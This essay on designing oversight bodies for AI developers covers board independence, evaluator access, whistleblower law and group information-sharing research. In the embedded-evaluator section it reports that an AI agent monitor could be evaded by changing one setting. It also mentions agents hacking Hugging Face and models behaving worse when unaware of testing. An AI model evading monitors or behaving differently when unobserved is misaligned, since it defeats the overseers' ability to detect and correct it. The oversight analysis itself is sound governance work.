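Chinese companies have to disclose when an independent director dissents, and why. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) studied such votes from 2004 to 2012. They compared how different directors voted on the same proposal, so differences between boards or proposals alone can't explain the results. Directors with more of their career ahead of them or more reputation to protect were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later received more outside career opportunities and were less likely to be punished by regulators.

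Ma and Khanna (2016) reported less encouraging results in *Independent directors' dissent on boards*, also about China. They found that dissent made a director more likely to leave the market for directorships altogether, and that independent directors tended to dissent after the chair who had appointed them had left the board, or in the last 60 days before they or the chair departed. Although formally independent throughout, many seem to have waited to dissent until their relationship with the chair no longer mattered.

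The two studies reach different conclusions about how dissent affects a director's career, and both concern commercial disputes in a country with its own business culture. Still, both suggest that directors consider who will learn of their dissent and who can retaliate. When a company keeps its oversight body's votes secret, a member who objects may annoy the company without improving their reputation outside it.

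#### Financial ties

The best evidence on financial ties comes from the expert panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 panel members between 1997 and 2011. It compares members who had financial ties to the company behind the drug with members who had none.

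| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, relative to no ties | Chance of voting for it, if an untied member's chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the company | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | 54% |
| Sat on an advisory board for the company only | 4.97 | 83% |

The last column is calculated from the odds to make them easier to picture. The third row is a reason for concern about recruiting overseers from among a developer's advisers. These are correlations, and a company may invite people to advise it because they already like its drug. But whether the favorable view or the advisory role came first, the adviser is a poor choice to judge that company's product.

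Ties to several rival companies looked much less harmful than ties to one. Nearly everybody with the right skills for AI oversight has worked for or consulted for some developer, so a rule against all such ties would leave almost no qualified candidates. Barring ties to only the company under review would still remove the members most likely to be biased.

### Who appoints the members

Schuett and colleagues break the question of membership into practical choices, starting with who picks the first members. The company's directors can do it themselves, as Axon's did, or set up a formation committee, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues generally favour a formation committee because the job takes time and expertise that directors may not have.

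The first appointments to an oversight body can affect whether it survives, as Google's 2019 council shows. Google named eight members, who were to meet four times a year and publish summaries of their discussions. Employees petitioned against Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. The other disputed member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned publicly, and Google closed the council before it met.

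A member whom most employees dislike may well notice risks they don't, so a company that appoints only people its staff approve of will lose some coverage of those risks. But Google's council never got the chance to notice any. A formation committee could at least have asked employees about the candidates before announcing them.

#### Successors and terms

Either the company or the body itself can choose later members. Schuett and colleagues prefer that the body choose, since a company that fills every vacancy can gradually shift the body toward its own views. But people often favor candidates who resemble them. A body of alignment researchers that picks its own successors may end up with more alignment researchers, making its correlated errors worse with each vacancy. One remedy is to let the body choose but require it to publish, before it sees any names, a list of the problems its remaining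 members would miss.

Anthropic's trust combines the two approaches. Stokel-Walker reports that the company's founders helped select the first trustees, and that Kevin Frazier thinks this could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees then elect their successors.

The trustees serve only one-year terms. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, criticise this, along with the secrecy of the trust's governing agreement and shareholders' "little-understood powers to override trust decisions". They recommend fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board and are recommending conditions similar to their own, but staggered terms do make it harder to replace a majority quickly. If five members serve three-year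 terms that end at different times, no more than two seats come up in any year, whereas one-year terms allow all five to change hands.

Anthropic's trustees re-elect one another, so the main danger is that a troublesome trustee will be dropped by the other four rather than by the company. A trustee who keeps raising a concern that her colleagues find tiresome has to ask them for another term within twelve months. If the pattern at the Bank of England applies here, outsiders start to disagree seriously at about that time.

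#### Removal and pay

Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the body's code of conduct, and never for a position the member took on the merits. The reason matters more than the majority, because requiring four votes out of five does not protect a lone dissenter whose four colleagues are all fed up with her.

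Pay can compromise members, but so can a lack of pay, because only people with other income can afford to do a demanding job for free. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. With two official meetings a year, that came to $15,000 plus travel. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. Someone who earns that much may be reluctant to lose it, so generous pay makes protection from removal more important.

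Who controls the money also matters. Meta's board had an annual budget of $20 million when Schuett and colleagues wrote. Meta puts the money in a trust several years in advance, so it can't cut off funding in response to one decision it dislikes. Yoshino and Lemos go a bit further and ask for irrevocable funding.

#### Resigning as a last resort

Axon's board members had more influence by resigning than one might expect. A majority of them had advised the company not to run even a small trial of Taser drones with police. A few weeks later, Axon announced a bigger plan for Taser drones in schools. After nine of the eleven members resigned, the company paused the project.

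The resignations at Axon were a warning that changed a decision, but the members could only resign once. Axon replaced the board with an advisory council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. Resignation is also a weaker threat when only one person leaves, because a single departure is easy to explain away, so it may be no use to a member who is alone in her concern.

#### OpenAI's overlapping boards

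In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on long-term safety, left the company and wrote that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then formed its Safety and Security Committee, whose first members were mostly insiders. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, they included Altman, the chief scientist, the heads of several safety and security teams, and three other directors. The insiders knew the company, but the committee's job included reviewing processes that Altman and several other members were responsible for. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, became its chair.

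The committee now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, but the memorandum with California's attorney general gives him the right to observe meetings of the company's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Observer status is a sensible answer to the insider's dilemma, because an observer hears what the directors hear without sharing their responsibility for the business.

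It doesn't remove every tie. The foundation owned 26% of the company after the restructuring, so even a director who sits nowhere else helps run an organisation that gains financially when OpenAI does well. Christiano's career also shows how small the pool of candidates is. He once worked at OpenAI, was one of Anthropic's first trustees, and founded the research group that METR grew out of. METR is now an outside evaluator of both companies. By the logic of the drug panels, ties to rival companies are less of a problem than a tie to only one. But they make it likely that the overseers and the evaluators have learned to look for the same things.

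### What the body gets to see

Even a well-chosen, fearless group can't pool facts it never receives. Suppose a release has 100 problems and a group would catch 80 of them with full information, but the company's files contain evidence of only 60. If those 60 are as easy to catch as the rest, the group catches 48. Under the same assumption, a weaker group that would catch 60 with full information, but sees evidence of 90, catches 54.

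The evidence an oversight body doesn't see is unlikely to be typical of the whole. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can withhold information, present it selectively, send it late or bury it in a long document, and may do so unintentionally. They suggest that the body cross-check several sources, including internal auditors and a few trusted employees. They add that managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' reports too pessimistic.

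#### What OpenAI's board said it was not told

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave some in a podcast interview. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

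OpenAI's new board chair, Bret Taylor, disputed this picture, pointing to the independent review, which had not attributed the dismissal to safety worries. That doesn't contradict Toner's account of what the board was told, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive without having a particular danger in mind. But outsiders haven't seen enough of the evidence to judge how serious the gaps in the board's information were.

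The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they depended on him for much of what they knew. If Toner is right about the safety processes, no change in the board's membership could have solved that problem.

#### The promise of employee-like access

One way to avoid that dependence is to send in outsiders who can inspect the company directly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 12 September Altman promised much the same for OpenAI.

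*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators need to test the company's systems directly, talk to its staff and read its records, because each of these can expose gaps in the others. It also says that the company should provide any further access they request or explain why not.

Two trials had already shown what this can achieve. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. For example, the monitor only checked activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could escape monitoring by changing one setting on the computer. A summary of the monitor's success rate would not have revealed this weakness to an oversight body.

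The second trial went less smoothly. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two, but they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's promise in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that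 METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to take much of the assessment on trust, although METR had the right to say so and to describe what was missing.

#### What OpenAI offered in November

OpenAI announced its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of them have published terms that make the limits fairly clear. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how its team will look for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

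| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people for four months | On-site staff, whom OpenAI must approve, for six weeks |
| What they can examine | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety documents |
| Main limits on publishing | Can't use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
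| Redactions | OpenAI can ask for them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for them; Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, was unimpressed by OpenAI's new safety program. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

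OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that people should welcome the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, and also say plainly that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because the assessors mostly can't do what an employee can and ask the person at the next desk what went wrong last week.

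Some of the restrictions are reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice for security flaws. A company also has to protect its trade secrets and employees' private messages. The rule about conversations is harder to defend, because staff are most useful to an evaluator when they say something that isn't in the official documents.

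For an oversight body, though, limits on publishing matter much less than limits on access. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can take concerns straight to the committee if talks with the company fail. The committee may learn things the public can't, but it won't learn what Transluce wasn't allowed to look at. Its members should therefore read Transluce's list of refused requests first.

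#### Whether the evaluators are independent

An embedded evaluator faces the same trade-off as a board member. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

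The point about authority is correct, but it applies to every voluntary arrangement in the industry. The social ties are a real weakness, but METR still found flaws that embarrassed its host and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues from outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings. An oversight body could similarly ask a second organisation with different social ties to examine the same system.

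### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators and oversight bodies rely on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give very different accounts of what happened.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers over a breach of trust. Its investigation found that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company added on 9 October that they had violated clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not said publicly what information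 was involved. Employers often can't discuss such details, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in controlling who shares its secrets outside the company. Outside evaluators also need that control, because no company will open its systems to them if it expects leaks.

The researchers gave their side in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and they deny having been the source of a leak to the press. They describe three separate situations:

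- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says that the company was still developing its policies as the investigation went on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by humans. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
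- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to do so, and that she reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

Balesni went further in a post on X, saying he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI rejects that claim.

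The cases of Korbak and Balesni depend largely on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, and the letter says that people were working them out at the time. Wang's case depends on what happened with one email account. An outsider can't settle either question, but the Safety and Security Committee could by asking for the written policies, the dates they took effect and the messages in dispute. It could then reassure the remaining staff if the rules were clear and the three broke them, or have the rules rewritten if they were vague.

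The committee has reason to look into this whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but they have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published figures on how staff have behaved since. Still, employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably have fewer of them, so the committee will hear less. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. The November terms for assessors make the rules clearer, but mainly by allowing fewer conversations.

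### What the law protects

Until recently, an employee at an AI company who wanted to report a danger had little legal protection unless the company was also breaking a law. Contracts could also stop people from talking. In May 2024 it came out that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised, and the company dropped the practice.

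California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about danger even if the company has broken no other law. A developer of frontier models may not forbid or punish a report by an employee whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

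The law covers reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, to the employee's superiors and to colleagues with the authority to investigate. In court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports and responses to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anthropic's trustees and Kolter are not directors of the companies they oversee, so the law doesn't guarantee that they will see these reports. A company that wants its oversight body to see them should write that into the body's charter.

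SB 53 leaves out many people and situations. It does not protect a sales engineer who discovers a danger, though California's general whistleblower law covers her if she reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law. SB 53's protected channels do not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The open letter doesn't say that any of the three researchers had made a report under SB 53, and talking to METR would not have counted as one. The law may also not cover a safety test that the company has secretly rigged, if the danger it hides is not large enough and the company has broken none of SB 53's own rules.

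The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and non-executive members of a company's supervisory bodies as well as employees. Since August 2026, it has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. Under some conditions, such as imminent danger to the public, it also protects people who go public.

SB 53 protects only employees, so an outside member of an oversight body in California who reports the company to the attorney general can't rely on it. Any protection has to come from the terms of her appointment, which should say that the company can't remove her, cut her pay or sue her for taking a safety concern to the authorities. She should ask for these terms before she accepts the seat.

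## Getting members to share what only they know

A member can have full access to the company and firm protection against removal, and still leave a meeting without mentioning the one thing only she knows. This can happen without anyone silencing her, if the discussion stays on what everyone has read and her point never seems to fit.

Psychologists study this problem by controlling who knows what before a discussion. *Shared information* means facts that all the members hold beforehand, and *unshared information* means facts that only one of them holds. Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether an AI company should release a model now or delay it:

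| Fact | Favours | Who knows it before the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused nearly all harmful requests in the standard tests | Release | All three |
| A month's trial with customers passed without incident | Release | All three |
| The model behaves worse when it shows no sign of recognising a test | Delay | Alignment researcher |
| A former contractor's account can still download the model's weights | Delay | Security engineer |
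| The biology tests left out practical laboratory advice | Delay | Virologist |

Each reviewer knows the same two reasons to release and a different reason to delay. If every fact counts equally, all three arrive in favour of release, even though together they know three reasons to delay and only two to release. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, a group task that members can get right only by combining facts that each of them alone knows. If each reviewer decides that her own worry is outweighed and doesn't mention it, the body approves the release unanimously and the minutes record no doubts.

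The developer writes much of the file that every member of an oversight body reads, so the shared facts will often favour release, while warnings are more likely to come from something only one member knows.

### The student caucus

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes the original experiment, run at Miami University in Ohio. Students met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

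In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. Different students got different good points, so the group together still had all eight. The researchers told everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with a hidden profile, 18% did.

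Discussion often made matters worse. When the researchers arranged the facts to favour B, 61% of students preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards. After the discussion, students also remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand.

Seven hidden-profile groups did choose A, and every one of them happened to start with at least two members who already preferred him. No student who was alone in preferring A ever won a group over. Seven groups are not many, but like the product recall study, they suggest that the pass-through probability is lower for a member who is alone. (Groups whose members disagree from the start often do better on hidden profiles, although in this experiment a split between B and C made no difference.)

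### What the pooled studies found

Researchers have since repeated the task many times, lately with AI agents as well as people. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with the proportion of unshared facts that groups mentioned at all, but only 0.25 with the proportion of the discussion they spent on those facts. So a chair should worry more about whether each member's facts have come out than about how long the group discusses them.

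*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Team performance correlated more strongly with sharing facts that other members lacked (0.50) than with general openness, such as keeping one another up to date (0.32). Friendly, talkative meetings are therefore poor evidence that members are telling each other anything new.

Groups also strongly favoured shared facts. The correlation between whether a fact was shared and how much groups discussed it was 0.69, where zero would mean no favouritism. Whether a model is safe enough to release is mostly a matter of judgement, and on such matters the correlation was 0.86, though from only four studies, compared with 0.62 on tasks with a demonstrable answer.

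A smaller meta-analysis, of 45 results from 20 publications, also found that groups favour shared facts, but by less than expected. The bias was smaller when groups had few options to choose from, as an oversight body often does.

#### The cost of little overlap

Members share less when their knowledge overlaps less, and this is the finding that matters most for complementary groups. In the studies that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch pooled, groups of similar people shared more (a correlation of 0.22, from nine studies), as did groups in which more members could have found the answer without discussion (0.52, from four studies).

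When an appointing committee chooses a virologist, a fraud investigator and a security engineer because they know different things, those members will therefore tend to tell each other less. This is the best evidence so far that the pass-through probability depends on who the members are, as well as on how the chair runs the meeting. In the ten-problem example, a modest fall in that probability for lone members was enough to make the group with full coverage do worse than the three top scorers.

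However, we can't tell from these correlations whether the real fall is that large. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the differences between groups in how much they share. Some of the studies also measured similarity by asking members how alike they felt, and the answers may partly reflect how well they got on. In *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, Hastie (2011) reviewed much of the same research for American intelligence agencies and still advised them to err on the side of diversity, because organisations tend to make teams too uniform. He also thought most teams were too large, and suggested about five members.

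### Why unshared facts stay unshared

A fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up than a fact everyone knows, partly because fewer people can mention it. This is true even if nobody is timid or biased. If each member of a five-person body has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all five know goes unmentioned only if all five fail to raise it, so it has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of coming up.

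The problem gets worse when the group needs to hear several warnings. In the release example, the case for delay wins the count only if the reviewers hear all three. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of mentioning her warning, the group hears all three one time in eight. Even if each has a 90% chance, it hears all three only 73% of the time.

People also respond better to shared facts, because others can confirm them. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated a partner as more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported the rater's view. This encouraged the partner to mention more such facts. A member who brings up an awkward fact gets none of this encouragement and may reasonably conclude that nobody wants to hear it.

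#### Trading preferences first

Many meetings start with a quick round in which everyone states their position. This saves time if they agree, but it can keep the group from solving a hidden profile, because the facts each member holds make the wrong option look best.

In 2010, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt tested how learning other members' preferences affects decisions, in experiments that Nicholson and colleagues summarise. The researchers showed some participants made-up preferences that supposedly came from their fellow group members. Of these participants, 28% found the right answer, compared with 61% of those who saw no preferences. Seeing preferences lowered the success rate even when one supposed member preferred the right option. When real groups then met face to face, 40% solved the problem if members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% if they exchanged preferences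 first.

This is one of the easiest improvements a chair can make. The chair only has to stop the company's representative or the most senior member from opening the discussion with "I think we're all comfortable with this one".

#### Discounting what doesn't fit

Even if a chair gets members to share every fact, the group may still choose wrongly, because people judge new facts by the opinion they already have. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants read the record of a discussion that included every fact, and still hardly ever solved the problem.

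Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, removed the group discussion. Their participants chose among three candidates for a professorship using three lists of facts. Each list alone favoured candidate B, but together they showed that candidate A was the best.

| How participants received the facts | Who found the best candidate |
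|---|---|
| One list, then a first choice, then the other two lists | 25% of 16 people |
| All three lists at once | 78% of 18 people |
| One complete list without repetition | 87% of 15 people |
| One list each and a first choice, then a discussion in threes | 7% of 15 groups |

The people in the first two rows ended up seeing identical lists. The main difference was that those in the first row had already made a choice, and most of them stuck to it.

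Faulmüller and colleagues used the 25% to calculate how groups would do if discussion itself caused no losses. If every fact came out and one member who saw the right answer could always persuade the other two, a group of three would fail only when all three members clung to the wrong answer, which would happen 0.75³ = 42% of the time. If groups decided by majority instead, they would need at least two members who saw the right answer, and only 16% would succeed.

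The 42% is a rough estimate, because the 25% comes from just 16 people. The true rate for individuals could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 49%, which would make the failure rate for ideal groups anywhere from 72% down to 13%. But the gap between 25% and 78% is too large to be due to chance.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that people weren't simply following the crowd. Participants first read facts that pointed to one candidate. After reading everything, 58% stayed with him, both when the other members' facts supported him and when they did not.

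This can happen without any dishonesty. People accept a fact that fits what they believe and look harder at one that doesn't, which makes them more likely to find something wrong with it. A reviewer who has decided that a model is safe will ask whether the virologist's test used realistic questions, but may never ask the same about the tests the model passed.

An AI company can help by sending its oversight body all the material at the same time. If the members receive the company's summary on Monday and the outside evaluator's report on Thursday, they have three days to form an opinion from the summary alone, and the evaluator then has to change their minds.

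### Memory and money

Students have little reason to care which imaginary candidate wins, so they may not try very hard. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested this by paying them. Each candidate had positive, neutral or negative ratings on 16 characteristics. Students earned a dollar for each positive rating of the candidate their group chose and lost 50 cents for each negative one.

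Money didn't help. Working from memory, groups of four found the best candidate in 2 of 18 attempts, worse than guessing. When the same students could bring their information sheets to the discussion, they succeeded in all 12 attempts. The attempts with notes always came last, so practice may have contributed, but in a second experiment groups working from memory did not improve steadily over five rounds.

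Before the first set of discussions, students had remembered only about a third of what they had read, so Lightle and colleagues cut the number of characteristics to seven for the second experiment. Students then remembered 85% of their facts correctly. If they had pooled everything they remembered, they should have solved 78% of the problems, but they solved 35%.

Much of the shortfall arose because students had misremembered about 13% of the facts. Other members usually corrected mistakes about shared facts (in 124 of 141 cases), but nobody could correct mistakes about unshared ones. Lightle and colleagues calculate that if groups had been able to correct both kinds of mistake equally often, they would have solved about 67% of the problems. Groups may spend so long on shared facts partly because those are the only ones on which members can catch each other's errors.

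The paid students showed little of the stubbornness that Faulmüller's team found. In 93% of cases, groups chose the candidate who scored best on the checklist they had filled in together. The dollar values probably explain this, because nobody could argue that a positive rating was worth less than a dollar. Facts about an AI model have no agreed value, so members of an oversight body can easily argue that a warning matters little.

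Members of a real body can bring their files, which solves the memory problem, but mistakes can still go uncorrected. If the virologist has misread a test report and no other member can read one, nobody will notice. Lightle and colleagues suggest having some people duplicate each other's work, which is another argument for groups with some overlap between members, like A, B and D in the ten-problem example. A body too small for that could ask an outside virologist to check any finding on which a decision depends.

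### Testing the remedies

Researchers have tried many ways to improve matters. Nicholson and colleagues sort some of them by their results, citing an experiment for each:

| Remedy | More facts exchanged? | Better decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the group accountable to an outside audience | No | No |
| Training members to watch for missing information | Yes | Not shown |
| Having each member argue for a different option | Yes | No |
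| Making clear which member knows what | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking all the options | Yes | Yes |

One experiment per remedy is thin evidence, but the first row should worry anyone who hopes that publishing an oversight body's decisions will be enough to make its members share what they know. The third row comes from *Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues. The groups in that experiment discussed more facts of both kinds but made no better decisions, as one would expect if people discount facts that contradict their first view.

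Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more when someone structured the discussion, for instance by telling them to go through all the information before deciding (a correlation of 0.41 across 13 studies).

#### Announcing who knows what

Hastie also concludes that a varied team needs to know its members' specialities to give each job to the right person. A chair can easily circulate a page listing what each member knows, in terms specific enough to act on, such as "has investigated romance scams for eleven years".

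Even professionals often fail to find out what their teammates know. *The Science of Teamwork in the Intelligence Community* (Ferringer, 2024) describes an exercise that the CIA devised after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scientists and engineers on "red teams" planned terrorist attacks, and "blue teams" of intelligence and law enforcement officers tried to work out their plans. The red teams began by taking stock of what each member knew, including from hobbies. The blue teams looked for help outside, and two of them sent more than 150 requests for information in a week. Meanwhile, an observer wrote of one blue-team member who knew a great deal about the subject, "Nobody is asking for his input." A teammate told a computer scientist, "Honey, let us handle this," when she tried to explain the terrorists' likely cyber tactics.

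The blue teams struggled to detect the plots, but this wasn't a controlled comparison of the two sides, because they had different tasks. The psychologist Anita Williams Woolley, who worked on the research, thinks the attackers found it easier to cooperate partly because they had one plan to make, while the defenders had to consider every possible threat. An AI oversight body has the defenders' job. The exercise also complicates the earlier suggestion that requests for information are a good sign in a board, since a body can request too many outside reports and still not hear from the member who could interpret them.

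#### Writing down concerns before the meeting

Committees often ask members to send in written views before they meet. Whether this helps probably depends on what the members write. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, every student privately recorded a preferred candidate before the discussion, and the groups still chose poorly. In Faulmüller's experiment, people who had made a first choice did far worse than those who hadn't. Asking members to answer "Do you support release?" in advance may therefore fix their opinions before they have heard what the others know.

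It seems safer to ask members only for facts and concerns, and to send everyone the combined list before anyone states a preference. The list would share facts that only one member knew, even if that member is shy, and nobody would have to rely on memory. None of the experiments above tested this exact procedure, but the results for exchanging facts first (40% against 7%) and for keeping notes in hand both suggest it would help.

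#### Ranking every option

A group that only has to name its favourite option can stop talking as soon as most members agree. Having to rank all the options makes the group consider the others too. An AI oversight body might rank four options: release now, release to a few customers, delay for a month of tests, or don't release. To decide where the delay ranks, the members have to discuss what the tests might find, which gives the virologist a chance to speak up.

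Nicholson and colleagues mention a related 2015 experiment by Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer. Some groups resolved to review the advantages of the options they didn't prefer. Other groups did better by making the same resolution as an "if-then" plan, which tied the review to the moment just before their final decision. A reminder at that point in the chair's agenda could serve the same purpose.

Nicholson's team also devised an exercise in which a group makes a decision, imagines that it has gone badly wrong, lists the reasons and considers whether to change the decision. In two studies with a hiring task, the exercise improved both information sharing and decisions. It seems well suited to safety work because people who have to explain an imagined disaster can mention an awkward fact without appearing to attack the plan.

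#### Allowing more time

Untrained groups tend to discuss shared facts first and unshared ones later, so a chair who ends a meeting early may not hear the unshared facts she needs. But extra time does little by itself. In an experiment with groups of four and eight, longer discussions were no more likely to produce accurate decisions.

Winquist and Larson (1998) suggest why in *Information pooling*. Their groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked mostly about facts that all three members already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they chose. A chair with time to spare could therefore set aside the last part of the meeting for points that nobody has raised yet.

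#### Planning how to use the experts

The remedy most relevant to a body of specialists is a planning step. In *Bringing in the Experts*, Woolley, Gerbasi and colleagues (2008) gave teams an analytic problem. Only some teams included members with expert-level mental abilities of the kind the problem required. The researchers had some teams of each type plan together how they would work.

Teams needed both experts and planning to do well. Having experts but no planning lowered performance. Teams that planned were more likely to combine their information on the key parts of the problem, which explained how having both experts and planning improved their results.

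This is only one experiment, and its "experts" had unusual mental abilities rather than long professional experience. But it suggests that if a committee carefully chooses members with complementary skills and then gives them no help working together, the body could perform worse than one with less talented members.

A plan for the three reviewers in the release example could be quite short. They might agree on who will read which part of the file, what each will report on even if nobody asks, and which findings they need to read together. For instance, the alignment researcher's discovery that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test should make the virologist doubt every reassuring result in the biology tests, but neither of them would see that without the other.

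### How students differ from a standing AI body

Most hidden-profile experiments use students who meet once. Members of an oversight body have the advantage that they can keep notes, adjourn, ask the company for more evidence, return to a question the following month and get to know each other. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, reports a murder mystery experiment with three-person groups. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when individual members held critical clues alone. The familiar groups pooled their information, whereas the strangers merely added up their opinions. A body that replaces most of its members every year loses some of the benefit of familiarity.

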